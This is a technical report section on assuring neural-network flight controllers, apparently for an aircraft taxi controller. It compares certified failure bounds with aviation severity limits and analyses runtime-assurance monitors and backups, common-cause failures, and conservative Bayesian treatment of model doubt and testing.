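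### The gap for each severity class

The next table gives the distance to each aviation limit in orders of magnitude. It assumes one mission per flight, except for the taxi example, which uses the bound of 0.45 from joining 60 windows. It also assumes that the controller may use the whole allowance for the failure condition.

| Result | Failure bound per flight | Minor (10⁻³) | Major (10⁻⁵) | Hazardous (10⁻⁷) | Catastrophic (10⁻⁹) |
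|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking car, one use of 5 steps | 0.46 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| Taxi example | 0.45 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| Inverted pendulum, 2022 | 0.079 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Tilt-rotor | 0.05 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 7.7 |
| Linearised aircraft | 0.01 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Logarithmic certificates, highest result | 10⁻⁶ | Met | Met | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Only the logarithmic certificates meet any of the limits. In their own models, their certified probabilities are a factor of 1,000 below the limit for a minor condition and a factor of 10 below the limit for a major condition. Ten missions per flight would eliminate the margin for a major condition.

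A result of this quality would be useful for the taxi controller. Each flight has two taxis, one before take-off and one after landing, so a certified failure bound of 10⁻⁶ per taxi would give a total of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per flight, which is exactly the controller's budget for a wheel leaving the pavement. However, the team would need to prove this bound for a loop that includes a camera, and the published result is for small systems whose state the controller knows.

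The sampled method in *Training with Hard Constraints* gives a probability close to the same level for a much larger system. It reaches 0.999994 on a benchmark with ten state variables after only 94 seconds of computing, and the corresponding failure bound of 6 × 10⁻⁶ would be within the major limit. These figures hold only if the certificate's conditions are also true at the states the method did not sample. With very high confidence, the conditions fail for at most 0.013 percent of states, weighted by how often the method samples each region. Since only a tenth of the samples come from the starting set, as much as 0.13 percent of that set could violate the conditions. Runs that start in or pass through violating states have no proved bound, so an assessor cannot enter 6 × 10⁻⁶ in a fault tree.

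## Adding a monitor and a backup controller

When a proof cannot show that a controller's failure probability meets the target, other equipment can catch some of the failures. In runtime assurance, a monitor watches an untrusted controller and switches to a trusted backup before harm occurs. The certificate then bounds how often the aircraft needs the backup, and the assessor must also estimate in what fraction of those cases the monitor and backup fail to prevent harm.

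### The handover

*Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a set of NASA recommendations (Brat and Pai, 2023), divides the arrangement into four functions. Input assurance checks that the monitor and the backup receive valid data. The monitor checks for signs of danger, a switch disconnects the neural controller when the monitor triggers it, and the backup takes over. The backup may do much less than the neural controller, provided it keeps the aircraft safe.

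On a taxiway, the backup controller could simply brake the aircraft to a halt. The monitor then has to switch to the backup while the aircraft is still in the recoverable set, which is the set of states from which braking can save it.

Suppose the brakes take half a second to respond to a call for rescue and then slow the aircraft at 2 m/s². At 5 m/s, it rolls 2.5 m before braking and 6.25 m while braking, or 8.75 m in all. If it is heading away from the centreline at a constant angle θ, it stops inside the 8 m limit only if

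distance from the centreline + 8.75 × sin θ < 8 m.

The monitor has to act before the aircraft is 6.5 m from the centreline if the heading error is 10 degrees, and before it is 3.0 m away if the error is 35 degrees. At 30 knots, the same aircraft needs 67 m to stop, and a 10-degree error carries it almost 12 m sideways over that distance, so braking would be too late even if it began on the centreline.

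Brat and Pai recommend that developers verify that the backup is safe from any viable state in which the monitor might switch to it. Developers could work out those states in advance. In *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems*, Baheri, Ren and colleagues (2022) propose monitors that run reachability analysis while the aircraft is operating, to compute the states the system could reach.

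To limit the number of rescues, the verifiers have to treat every state outside the recoverable set as unsafe. A bound on the chance of crossing the pavement edge is not enough, because the monitor steps in well before the edge. Shrinking the safe region usually lowers the certified probability of staying inside it, but the calculations below assume that the verifiers have proved the same 0.99.

### From Simplex to F3269

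The idea is older than neural controllers. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which let engineers try new control software on a running system with a simple, well-understood controller ready to take over.

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) applies Simplex to a case very similar to the taxi controller. A neural network at Collins Aerospace estimates the centreline's position from camera images and guides the steering. Three conventional monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the line independently of the network, using GPS, image processing and inertial sensors. Software selects the monitor with the highest confidence and commands the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and monitors time to improve their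 estimates.

To provoke failures, Cofer used a network trained only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The test shows that the mechanism can work but doesn't provide a failure rate. Cofer also cautions that the approach helps only if the monitors and the backup are easier to verify than the network.

The standards body ASTM International published F3269, a practice for such arrangements in unmanned aircraft, in 2017. According to Cofer, one aim was to let developers change the complex function later without recertifying the whole vehicle. The title of the next edition, *F3269-21* (2021), says "aircraft systems" instead of "unmanned aircraft systems". This edition specifies an input manager, a safety monitor, a recovery function and a switch, and its worked examples include a machine-learning autopilot.

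Brat and Pai's recommendations mostly agree with the ASTM practice but differ on how much a backup should reduce the assurance required of the untrusted function. ASTM supports using runtime assurance around functions that have not gone through the traditional development process. Brat and Pai keep the assurance obligations on the untrusted function, as a further layer of defence. They also recommend that the assurance of the monitor and backup be at least as high as that of the function they protect.

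Existing guidelines for aircraft development give some credit for a monitor. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) cites a suggested design that meets development assurance level A, the strictest, with a level C main channel and a level A monitor.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), the final report of an FAA-funded project, assesses runtime assurance among other ways to limit the risk from learned components. It recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research on real-time monitoring. Its caution is consistent with the incremental approach in the FAA's roadmap for AI safety. An applicant can therefore follow an established architecture in runtime assurance, but still has to justify the failure probabilities it claims.

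### Rescues per flight

If every failed rescue ends in a catastrophe, then

catastrophes per flight = rescues needed per flight × probability that the monitor or backup fails when needed.

The same relation sets the requirement for a boiler's shut-off valve. Here, the network's mistakes take the place of the pressure surges. If the assessor divides the failure probability per flight by the flight's length, the catastrophic limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour allows 2 × 10⁻⁹ per two-hour flight. The FAA's one-hour rule would halve that allowance and the figures in the last column of this table.

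| Certified failure bound per ten-second window | Rescues per flight, at most | Permitted failure probability of the rescue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.45 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻³ | 0.058 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.006 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |

With the present certificate, the bound is 0.45 rescues per flight, and only about four in a billion rescues may fail. This requirement is barely easier to meet than the original target, so the backup would have to provide nearly all of the safety. The table also assumes that the network stays off for the rest of the flight after a rescue. If the crew re-engaged the network after each rescue, the bound would be 0.60 rescues per flight and the requirement would be slightly stricter.

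If the controller is certified to 10⁻⁶ per window, the rescue can be allowed to fail about three times in 100,000, which is within SIL 4, the strictest industrial range for protection on demand. Showing this by testing at 95 percent confidence would take about 90,000 independent rescues without a failure, compared with more than 670 million for the controller certified to 0.01.

With a backup, someone must still prove, for the monitor and backup, every factor of ten in the failure probability that the verifiers cannot prove for the network. The notional hazard table of Durand and colleagues shows the same pattern. It sets a limit of 10⁻⁴ per approach for the monitored runway detector but keeps a limit of 10⁻⁹ for the functions that provide the aircraft's attitude and heading.

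The budget is much easier to meet for less severe effects. In the fault tree for a wheel leaving the pavement, the neural controller's budget was 2 × 10⁻⁶ per flight. With 6 × 10⁻⁵ rescues per flight, one rescue in 30 could fail without exceeding that budget.

### What breaks the multiplication

The second factor in the formula is the chance that the monitor and backup controller fail to rescue the system when the network has already failed. This chance can be much higher than their average failure rate across all situations, just as braking is more likely to fail on wet pavement.

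Suppose the rescue also fails in a small share of the situations where the network fails. The table is for the better controller, which needs 6 × 10⁻⁵ rescues per flight, and for a rescue that otherwise fails once in 100,000 attempts.

| Share of rescues lost to a common cause | Catastrophes per flight | Compared with the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Within it |
| 0.001% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | Within it |
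| 0.01% | 6.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 times too high |
| 0.1% | 6.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 30 times too high |
| 1% | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 300 times too high |

If a common cause disables the backup in 1 percent of rescues, the backup can reduce the risk by at most a factor of 100, however much it is otherwise improved. To meet the target, the network can then need rescuing at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ times per flight, which requires a certified failure bound of 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ per window. Few test programmes could detect a common cause that affects only one rescue in 10,000.

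If the monitor uses the same camera as the network, glare can cause errors in both. Cofer's three monitors reduce this risk by using different sensors, but they are not fully independent. The GPS monitor works out position by adding up velocity measurements, so its error grows until the image-processing monitor resets it. The inertial monitor takes its starting position from one of the other two. The error from a false centreline in the camera image could therefore spread to all three monitors. Littlewood and Rushby cite a 2008 A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in which the software that filtered readings of the wing's angle to the airflow used a poor algorithm and had no diverse backup. They conclude that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system.

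A single disturbance can defeat both channels. Ice, for example, can make the aircraft slide away from the centreline and lengthen its braking distance. The recoverable set calculated for dry pavement is then too large, so the monitor waits too long to switch to the backup controller. Separate sensors and computers don't prevent this, because the cause is outside the aircraft.

The runway alignment system of Paul and colleagues has three cameras, each with its own network. The flight management system must report a failure when all three results disagree for ten consecutive cycles. At ten cycles a second, this rule would add a second to the half-second delay in the taxi example. The aircraft would roll another 5 m before braking, so with a heading error of 35 degrees the monitor would have to act within 11 cm of the centreline instead of 3.0 m. A rule based on disagreement also misses errors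 that the networks share. If all three make the same position error at night, the system raises no alarm.

**Undetected faults in the monitor.** The crew can't see that the monitor has failed until the network makes a mistake, which happens about once in 17,000 flights (6 × 10⁻⁵ rescues per flight). A hidden fault like the one in the earlier example, which mechanics check for every 1,000 flights, would disable the monitor on about 0.5 percent of flights. This alone would cause 3 × 10⁻⁷ catastrophes per flight, 150 times the limit. An effective self-test before every flight would reduce the chance of a failed monitor to at most 10⁻⁵, which fits within the budget.

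False alarms from the monitor add demands on the backup controller, and the rescue may itself be dangerous. Suppose the monitor halts the aircraft unnecessarily on one flight in 100, and one in a million of these halts leads to a fatal collision with another aircraft. That gives 10⁻⁸ catastrophes per flight, five times the limit, even if the network never makes an error. Cofer's design includes a slow-down command, partly to avoid unnecessary stops on a runway.

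Attempts to suppress false alarms can disable real ones. On an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005, two engines lost power because their fuel tanks had run empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfers could not send its commands over the data bus. A separate unit was monitoring the fuel level, but the warning computer discarded its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. This condition made the monitor depend on the system it was supposed to check. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers may have added it to prevent false alarms.

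### A monitor that may be perfect

Two ordinary failure probabilities do not simply multiply, even when the channels have no shared part or identifiable common cause of failure. Suppose that channels A and B each fail on one demand in 1,000. If 1 percent of demands are hard, and each channel fails independently on a tenth of these and on no others, both fail on one demand in 10,000, whereas multiplying their failure probabilities would give one in a million.

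Littlewood and Rushby give the general formula as

probability that both fail = pfd_A × pfd_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where pfd is a channel's average probability of failure on demand and θ is its probability of failing on a particular kind of demand. The covariance, Cov, measures how far the two channels find the same demands difficult. Assessors typically do not know it and cannot easily estimate it.

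Littlewood and Rushby found a special case in which the covariance drops out. Channel A is complex and sometimes fails. Channel B is simple enough that it may have no faults, in which case it would never fail. They call a channel like B "possibly perfect" and use the probability that it is imperfect instead of its failure rate.

If B is perfect, the system cannot fail. If B is imperfect, they assume the worst, which is that B fails whenever A does. The system therefore fails only if A fails on this demand and B is imperfect. Perfection is a fixed property of B and doesn't vary from one demand to the next, so a failure of A, even on a hard demand, gives no information about it once the two probabilities are known. Hence

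probability of system failure ≤ p_A × p_B,

where p_A is the probability that A fails on a demand and p_B is the probability that B is imperfect.

An assessor is usually unsure of both probabilities, and the doubts can be linked. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood the requirements, B's developers may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby assign a probability C to the presence of a shared fault and assume that both channels fail if one exists. The bound becomes C + p_A × p_B, where p_A is A's failure probability and p_B is the probability that B is imperfect. If C = 10⁻⁵, p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁵.

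Half of that total is C, so better channels could at most halve it. The value of C comes from British practice, in which assessors commonly reject claims of failure probabilities below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system. An assessor who applied such a limit could approve the taxi controller's rescue function at 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per demand, but not at 4.4 × 10⁻⁹.

For an aircraft function that runs continuously, Littlewood and Rushby replace A's failure probability with a rate:

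system failure rate ≤ M + F × P,

where M is the rate of failures from mechanisms that both channels share, F is the main channel's failure rate and P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect. The neural controller can only take the part of the main channel, since its certificate openly allows failures. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of P between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for well-verified software. With 6 × 10⁻⁵ network failures per flight, even the best of these gives 6 × 10⁻⁹, three times the catastrophic limit, before adding M. A certificate of 10⁻⁷ per window would bring the product down to 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and leave 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ for shared mechanisms and for failures of the backup itself, such as worn brakes. For a wheel leaving the pavement, the least demanding value, 10⁻², is already enough.

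The product covers only the monitor's logic. A monitor can perform its check perfectly even if the check is a poor sign of danger. In 1997 an American Airlines A300 stalled, and its roll rate exceeded 40 degrees per second. A monitor, working as specified, treated such readings as implausible, inferred a fault in a data bus and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays during the recovery. Littlewood and Rushby therefore treat the quality of the check as a matter of reliability, which varies from one situation to another. The assessor has to account for it separately from P.

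They advise taking the monitored properties from the safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe, rather than from the software's own requirements. A taxi monitor should therefore check whether the aircraft can still stop on the pavement. Checking that the network's output is within its normal range would miss a plausible but wrong position.

An assessor may still reject a claim that a channel is perfect. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose failure probability is so small that it is practically as good as perfect.

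### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The best-known monitor with a backup controller in service is the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects against pilot error. It predicts the aircraft's path, warns the pilot of an imminent impact and pulls the aircraft up if the pilot does not respond. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Thuloweit's *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes how it saved a trainee who had lost consciousness under high acceleration.

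The new system succeeded because it acted automatically. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the F-16 previously had six warning systems that left the decision to the pilot, and the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. The warnings could not help an unconscious pilot, and they often came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off. The developers therefore required the new system to be "nuisance free", meaning that it would wait until almost the last moment when a pull-up would still work.

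The flight tests included more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in over 141 flight hours, according to Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*. If all of them succeeded and were representative of real emergencies, they would support a failure probability of at most about 0.002 per demand at 95 percent confidence. But the test team flew selected accident profiles rather than a random sample of emergencies. Engineers have also kept adjusting the system's path predictions and altitude margins, as Edwards AFB's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports, so results from an earlier version may not apply to a later one.

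The laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of the F-16 deaths that occur when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. If the remaining 2 percent is treated as a probability of failure on demand, it is 600 times the maximum that the catastrophic limit would allow for the taxi controller's rescue function, even with a network certified to 10⁻⁶ per window. A rescue function that failed 2 percent of the time would give the taxi controller 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ failed rescues per flight, which is within the limit for a wheel leaving the pavement.

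## Allowing for doubt about the model

An assessor is rarely certain that the model behind a certificate is good enough for the certificate to hold for the real system. Model doubt, d, is the assessor's probability that it is not. This probability is usually far larger than the failure probabilities in aviation targets, and it can determine what the assessor can claim.

### Adding doubt to the certified figure

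Let p be the certified failure bound. With probability 1 − d the model is adequate, and the system fails with probability at most p. With probability d the model is inadequate. The certificate then gives no information, so the assessor has to allow for certain failure. Together,

probability of failure ≤ (1 − d) × p + d × 1 = p + d − pd.

If the certified failure probability is p = 10⁻⁹ and the probability that the model is wrong is d = 0.001, the defensible claim is a failure probability of about 0.001. A better proof with p = 10⁻¹² would not meaningfully change that claim.

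Bishop and colleagues derived this formula for an expert who is fairly sure that a protection system's probability of failure on demand is below some value but can say nothing more about it. The probability the expert can claim is never smaller than their doubt that the true probability is below that value. An expert who believes the probability is below 10⁻⁴ and wants to use 10⁻³ as a safe figure needs 99.91 percent confidence in the 10⁻⁴ bound.

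The main example is the computer-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. In the early 1990s, experts could not agree that the evidence supported the required failure probability of 10⁻⁴. A review of the whole plant then found that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down. Some people at the time seem to have reasoned that, because they were reasonably confident in 10⁻⁴, they could treat 10⁻³ as the true value. By the formula, that argument works only if the doubt about 10⁻⁴ is below about 0.0009. After regulators licensed the reactor, statistical testing supported the 10⁻³ directly.

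A 1 percent doubt about the model (d = 0.01) barely changes the taxi controller's present certificate, raising its bound from 0.45 to 0.456 per flight. If the team improved the bound to 10⁻⁶ per flight, the same doubt would raise it to 0.01, which is 10,000 times the certified figure. The assessor adds d once per flight rather than once per ten-second window, because an inadequate model is inadequate in all 60 windows. It is also inadequate for every aircraft of the type, so even a small d is a chance that all of them are at risk.

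The claimed failure probability is lower if something limits the chance of failure even when the model is wrong. If that limit is q, the claim becomes (1 − d)p + dq. With d = 0.001 and q = 10⁻⁴, doubt about the model adds 10⁻⁷ instead of 0.001. A monitor and backup controller could provide such a limit, unless their design relies on the same faulty model. Failure-free operation also helps, because a controller that was certain to fail under real conditions would already have failed.

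### Searching for the worst prior

Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution, which is the probability the assessor assigns to each possible failure rate before the tests. It then gives more weight to the rates that make the test results more likely.

Few assessors can justify a complete prior. Analysts often choose a convenient formula, which adds assumptions nobody has evidence for. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn that these assumptions strongly affect the conclusion when the tests show few failures or none.

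Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less of the assessor, who states only a few beliefs, such as "I am 90 percent sure that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour". Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after the tests, and the assessor reports only that confidence. Bishop and colleagues introduced the idea for the probability of failure on the next demand. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied it to confidence in an upper limit on the failure rate.

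Suppose the assessor believes with probability θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to claim that it is at most b, which is higher than ε. The controller then runs for T hours without a failure. The worst prior has two parts:

- It puts all of θ at exactly ε. Of the rates the belief allows, this one is the least likely to survive the test, so it gains the least credit from success.
- It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above b. Those rates make the claim false, and the lowest of them is the most likely to survive the test.

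A system with a constant failure rate r survives T hours with probability e^(−rT). Bayes' theorem then gives

confidence in b = θe^(−εT) / [θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−bT)].

A certificate fits this form directly. It gives ε, the failure rate if the model is adequate, and the argument that the model is adequate gives θ, which equals 1 − d.

### Ten thousand hours without a failure

If θ = 0.9, ε = 10⁻⁹ per hour and the system has operated for T = 10,000 hours without failure, which is 60,000 flights for the taxi controller, then for a claim of b = 10⁻⁴ per hour, bT is 1 and e⁻¹ is 0.368. Confidence in the claim is therefore 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.368), or about 0.96.

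| Claimed limit per hour | Confidence before the test | Confidence after 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.90 | 0.999995 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.90 | 0.961 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.90 | 0.909 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.90 | 0.901 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.90 | 0.900 |

Surviving the 10,000-hour test barely raises confidence in the lower limits, because a system with a failure rate slightly above 10⁻⁶ per hour would also survive it about 99 percent of the time. Confidence that the rate is no higher than 10⁻⁹ would stay at 0.90 however long the test lasted, because the worst-case prior splits the belief between a rate of exactly 10⁻⁹ and one just above it, and no test can distinguish the two.

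The belief can reduce the testing needed for moderate claims. Reaching 95 percent confidence in 10⁻⁴ takes about 7,500 hours with θ = 0.9, compared with about 30,000 hours for a classical test, which uses no prior belief. With θ = 0.5 the two methods need nearly the same time, and with θ = 0.1 the conservative method needs about 51,000 hours.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car causes no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers, a classical analysis requires 275 million miles without a fatality. The conservative method requires 69 million miles if the assessor is 90 percent sure beforehand that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if the assessor is 10 percent sure.

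Under this method, a failure greatly increases the miles needed to support a claim. After one fatality, supporting a claim of about 4 × 10⁻⁹ per mile takes 3.9 billion miles, even with the 90 percent belief. Ordinary Bayesian inference with a uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, takes 1.15 billion.

### A figure for the fault tree

A fault tree needs a single failure probability, but confidence of 0.96 in a limit leaves open how bad the system is in the other 4 percent of cases. Bishop and colleagues get a single probability by averaging over the expert's uncertainty, again with the worst prior. Before any tests, this average is p + d − pd.

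After n demands without a failure, the worst prior can no longer put the doubt at certain failure, since such a system would have failed on the first demand. A very low failure probability would also contribute little to the average. The most damaging value lies in between, at roughly one failure in n demands, and a system that bad survives the test about 37 percent of the time. For small d, the claim is therefore approximately

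p + 0.37 × d/n.

This matches the results in their paper. An expert who is 99 percent confident that the failure probability is at most 0.0005 can claim a failure probability of only 0.0105 before testing. The claim falls to 0.00085 after 10 successful demands, 0.00054 after 100, and 0.000504 after 1,000, but it never falls below 0.0005.

The next table treats each hour as one demand and assumes a certified rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

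| Model doubt | No tests | 100 hours | 10,000 hours | 1 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

No practical test could establish a failure probability as low as 10⁻⁹, so the certificate is needed to do this for the case in which the model is adequate. The tests address the risk of failure if the model is inadequate. They have less to show, because that risk is already multiplied by the probability that the model is inadequate.

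For the taxi controller this could be practical. Suppose the team certifies a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per flight, half of the controller's budget for a wheel leaving the pavement. The other half has to cover doubt about the model. With d = 0.01, showing that it does takes about 3,700 flights without an excursion, or about 620 hours of taxiing. With d = 0.1, it takes about 39,000 flights. Testing without a certificate would take 1.5 million flights to support the full budget of 2 × 10⁻⁶ at 95 percent confidence, although that is a slightly different kind of claim.

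The assessor has to search again for the worst prior whenever the measure being assessed changes. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for one measure, such as confidence that the failure probability is below a limit, gives results that are too optimistic for another, such as the average failure probability.

### Putting a number on the doubt

A single value for d combines several doubts, which are easier to estimate separately. An assessor of the taxi certificate might write down:

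- an error in the proof or in the software that checked it, 0.01
- steering dynamics or disturbances that differ from the model, 0.05
- camera images unlike those from the model's stand-in for the camera, 0.04

The sum gives a d of at most 0.10, so θ = 0.9. If a second team checked the proof with different software, the first item might fall to 0.001, but the total would still be 0.091. In this example, the assessor would gain more from comparing the model with recordings of real taxiing.

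The value of such a comparison depends on how likely it is to expose an inadequate model. Suppose that d, the probability that the model is inadequate, is 0.3 before the comparison, and that an adequate model passes 95 percent of the time. If an inadequate model passes only 20 percent of the time, a pass reduces d to about 0.08. But if the error lies in the noise tail, which recordings hardly test, an inadequate model might pass 94 percent of the time, and d would stay at about 0.3.

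An assessor can also start from the record of similar models. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the fraction of similar systems, proved safe in a similar way, that turned out to be safe after long operation. The assessor then lowers this fraction to allow for weaknesses in the data, and can raise it again after failure-free simulation. If 20 earlier models were all safe in service, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate for short records, gives a 1 in 22 chance, or about 0.045, that the next one will be unsafe. Reaching 0.001 this way would take nearly 1,000 models, and certified neural controllers are too new to have such a record.

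Only expert judgement remains. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes one way to elicit it, by asking experts how much each of several alternative scenarios of success and failure would surprise them. The NUREG-1150 nuclear risk assessments used formal procedures of this kind for quantities with too little data. These procedures make a judgement more transparent and less prone to bias, but they don't uncover a true value of θ that exists independently of the expert.

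An assessor can also apply the method to one part of the model. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) uses conservative Bayesian inference to estimate the model's probabilities of catastrophic failure, because the data will contain no such failures. In the taxi model, the assessor could estimate the probability of a very large position error the same way.

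### Tests that could not have revealed a failure

The formulas above assume independent tests. To allow for clustered failures, Salako and Zhao let the assessor state a probability φ that outcomes cluster. In the extreme case, a controller either passes every test in a series or fails every one, depending on the conditions when the series began. If its overall failure probability is just above 10⁻⁴, it passes a series of any length with probability 0.9999, so a longer series gives no more evidence about whether it meets a limit of 10⁻⁴.

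If φ is above zero, confidence rises at first as failure-free tests accumulate, then falls towards zero. After enough tests, even a system that met its target should have failed at least once, so clustering becomes the better explanation for the lack of failures. For example, the tests may all have been easy, or the test equipment may have missed the failures.

For the earlier example, with φ = 0.01, confidence in 10⁻⁴ per hour after 10,000 hours is 0.954 instead of 0.961. With more testing, it levels off at about 0.989 and falls noticeably only after about a billion hours. The certified rate is so low that this fall has no practical effect, but an assessor who needs 99 percent confidence cannot get it from more hours of the same tests.

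Doubt about independence can greatly raise a claimed limit. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers 100,000 tests without a failure and a prior belief in a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁵. If the tests are certainly independent, they support a limit of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ with 99 percent confidence. A φ of only 0.0035 raises this limit to 0.1, about 2,000 times as high. The limit rises so much because 99 percent confidence allows only 1 percent of doubt, and a small suspicion of clustering is enough to use that up.

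The results are better if the system might have no faults, because a faultless system could produce any number of successes. Confidence then rises towards about θ/(θ + φ), where θ is the degree of belief that the system has no faults. With θ = 0.7 and φ = 0.05, this is 93 percent. A worst-case proof could support a similar belief about the taxi controller, because it shows that the failure probability is zero if the model, including its limit on disturbances, is adequate.

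A few test failures can also help. A controller that passes many tests and fails a few cannot be one that always passes or always fails, so confidence can eventually approach certainty, though each failure greatly increases the testing required. If there are no failures, the assessor needs separate evidence that the tests could have revealed one. The taxi team, for example, could show that its runs included rain, low sun and worn markings, and that its instruments would have recorded every excursion.

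### Doubting the statistics

Clustering is one example of a more general method. Salako and Zhao examine any statistical assumption by replacing the model with a slightly broader one that includes the original as a special case, and recalculating. The assumption is harmless if the conservative result barely changes, but if it changes a lot, the assessor should not rely on the simpler model. An assessor who also distrusts the broader model can widen it again.

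Salako and Muhammad do this for a classifier that can fail in two ways, such as a monitor that raises false alarms and also misses real dangers. In one scenario, the classifier makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions and then one mistake. Restoring 95 percent confidence takes about 10¹³ further correct decisions if the analysis accounts for which kind of mistake it was, but only about a thousandth as many if it doesn't. The less detailed data therefore give the more optimistic answer, even though both analyses use the worst prior. The method's guarantee applies only to the evidence and statistical model the assessor used.

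Until recently, researchers solved each version of the problem separately. In November 2025, Salako and Muhammad's *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* gave a general way to answer one common question, which is how low the probability could be that the software will handle the next m demands correctly, given its past successes and failures. The assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into intervals and states a belief for each. The worst prior puts the whole belief for each interval at a single point, usually one of its ends, and the paper's theorem shows how to find these points.

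They compare the result with ordinary Bayesian inference for a target of about 99 percent probability of handling the next 46 demands. A uniform prior requires 4,602 successful demands. If the assessor states only how much of that prior lies in each of three intervals, the conservative method requires 46,861. Both calculations assign the same probability to each interval, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from how the uniform prior spreads probability within the intervals. As the intervals become narrower, the conservative answer approaches the ordinary one.

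### Is the method too subjective or too pessimistic?

One objection is that θ is a judgement. For a claim of 10⁻⁴ per hour with 95 percent confidence, an assessor who puts θ at 0.85 will ask for about 12,000 failure-free hours of testing, while one who puts it at 0.95 will ask for none. Salako and Zhao describe eliciting prior beliefs as an open problem and recommend repeating the calculation with different values.

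Leaving doubt about the model out of the calculation is the same as setting d to zero, which is also a judgement and much harder to defend. Experts can reasonably judge whether a model is adequate. Bishop and colleagues point out that experts are poor at estimating the extreme tails of a distribution, but are probably more comfortable judging whether the designers of a simple system got it completely right. Judging a model's adequacy is closer to the latter. The certificate supplies the very small failure probability, and the expert only has to choose between values of d such as 0.01 and 0.1.

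Another complaint is that the results are too pessimistic to use. The worst prior concentrates all belief on a few values, which no real expert would do. In some cases, such as when the assessor has stated beliefs about only two intervals and the software has failed once, no number of later successes gives any assurance about future demands. Salako and Muhammad say it is "misguided" to call this too conservative, because the stated beliefs do not exclude the bad case. A less pessimistic result requires evidence that excludes it.

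One extra belief can greatly lower the claimed failure probability. For the expert who is 99 percent confident that the failure probability is at most 0.0005, Bishop and colleagues calculate a claim of 0.000504 after 1,000 successful demands. If the expert is also 90 percent confident that the system has no faults, the claim falls to 0.000032.

This reply is convincing for moderate targets but does not help much at 10⁻⁹. Salako and Muhammad accept that claims of ultra-high reliability depend strongly on prior beliefs. In the worked example, all the confidence in 10⁻⁹ came from the certificate and the case for its model rather than from the 10,000 hours.

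### When service differs from the tests

Zhao and colleagues extend the method to reuse test results under different service conditions, such as when a car that has driven safely in one city moves to another. The assessor states a confidence φ (unrelated to the φ for clustering) that the new city is no more dangerous. If φ is 1, all the old miles count. If φ is 0.99, a car that has driven the 69 million miles that were enough in the first city still needs 19 million in the second. If φ is 0.8, it needs 170 million.

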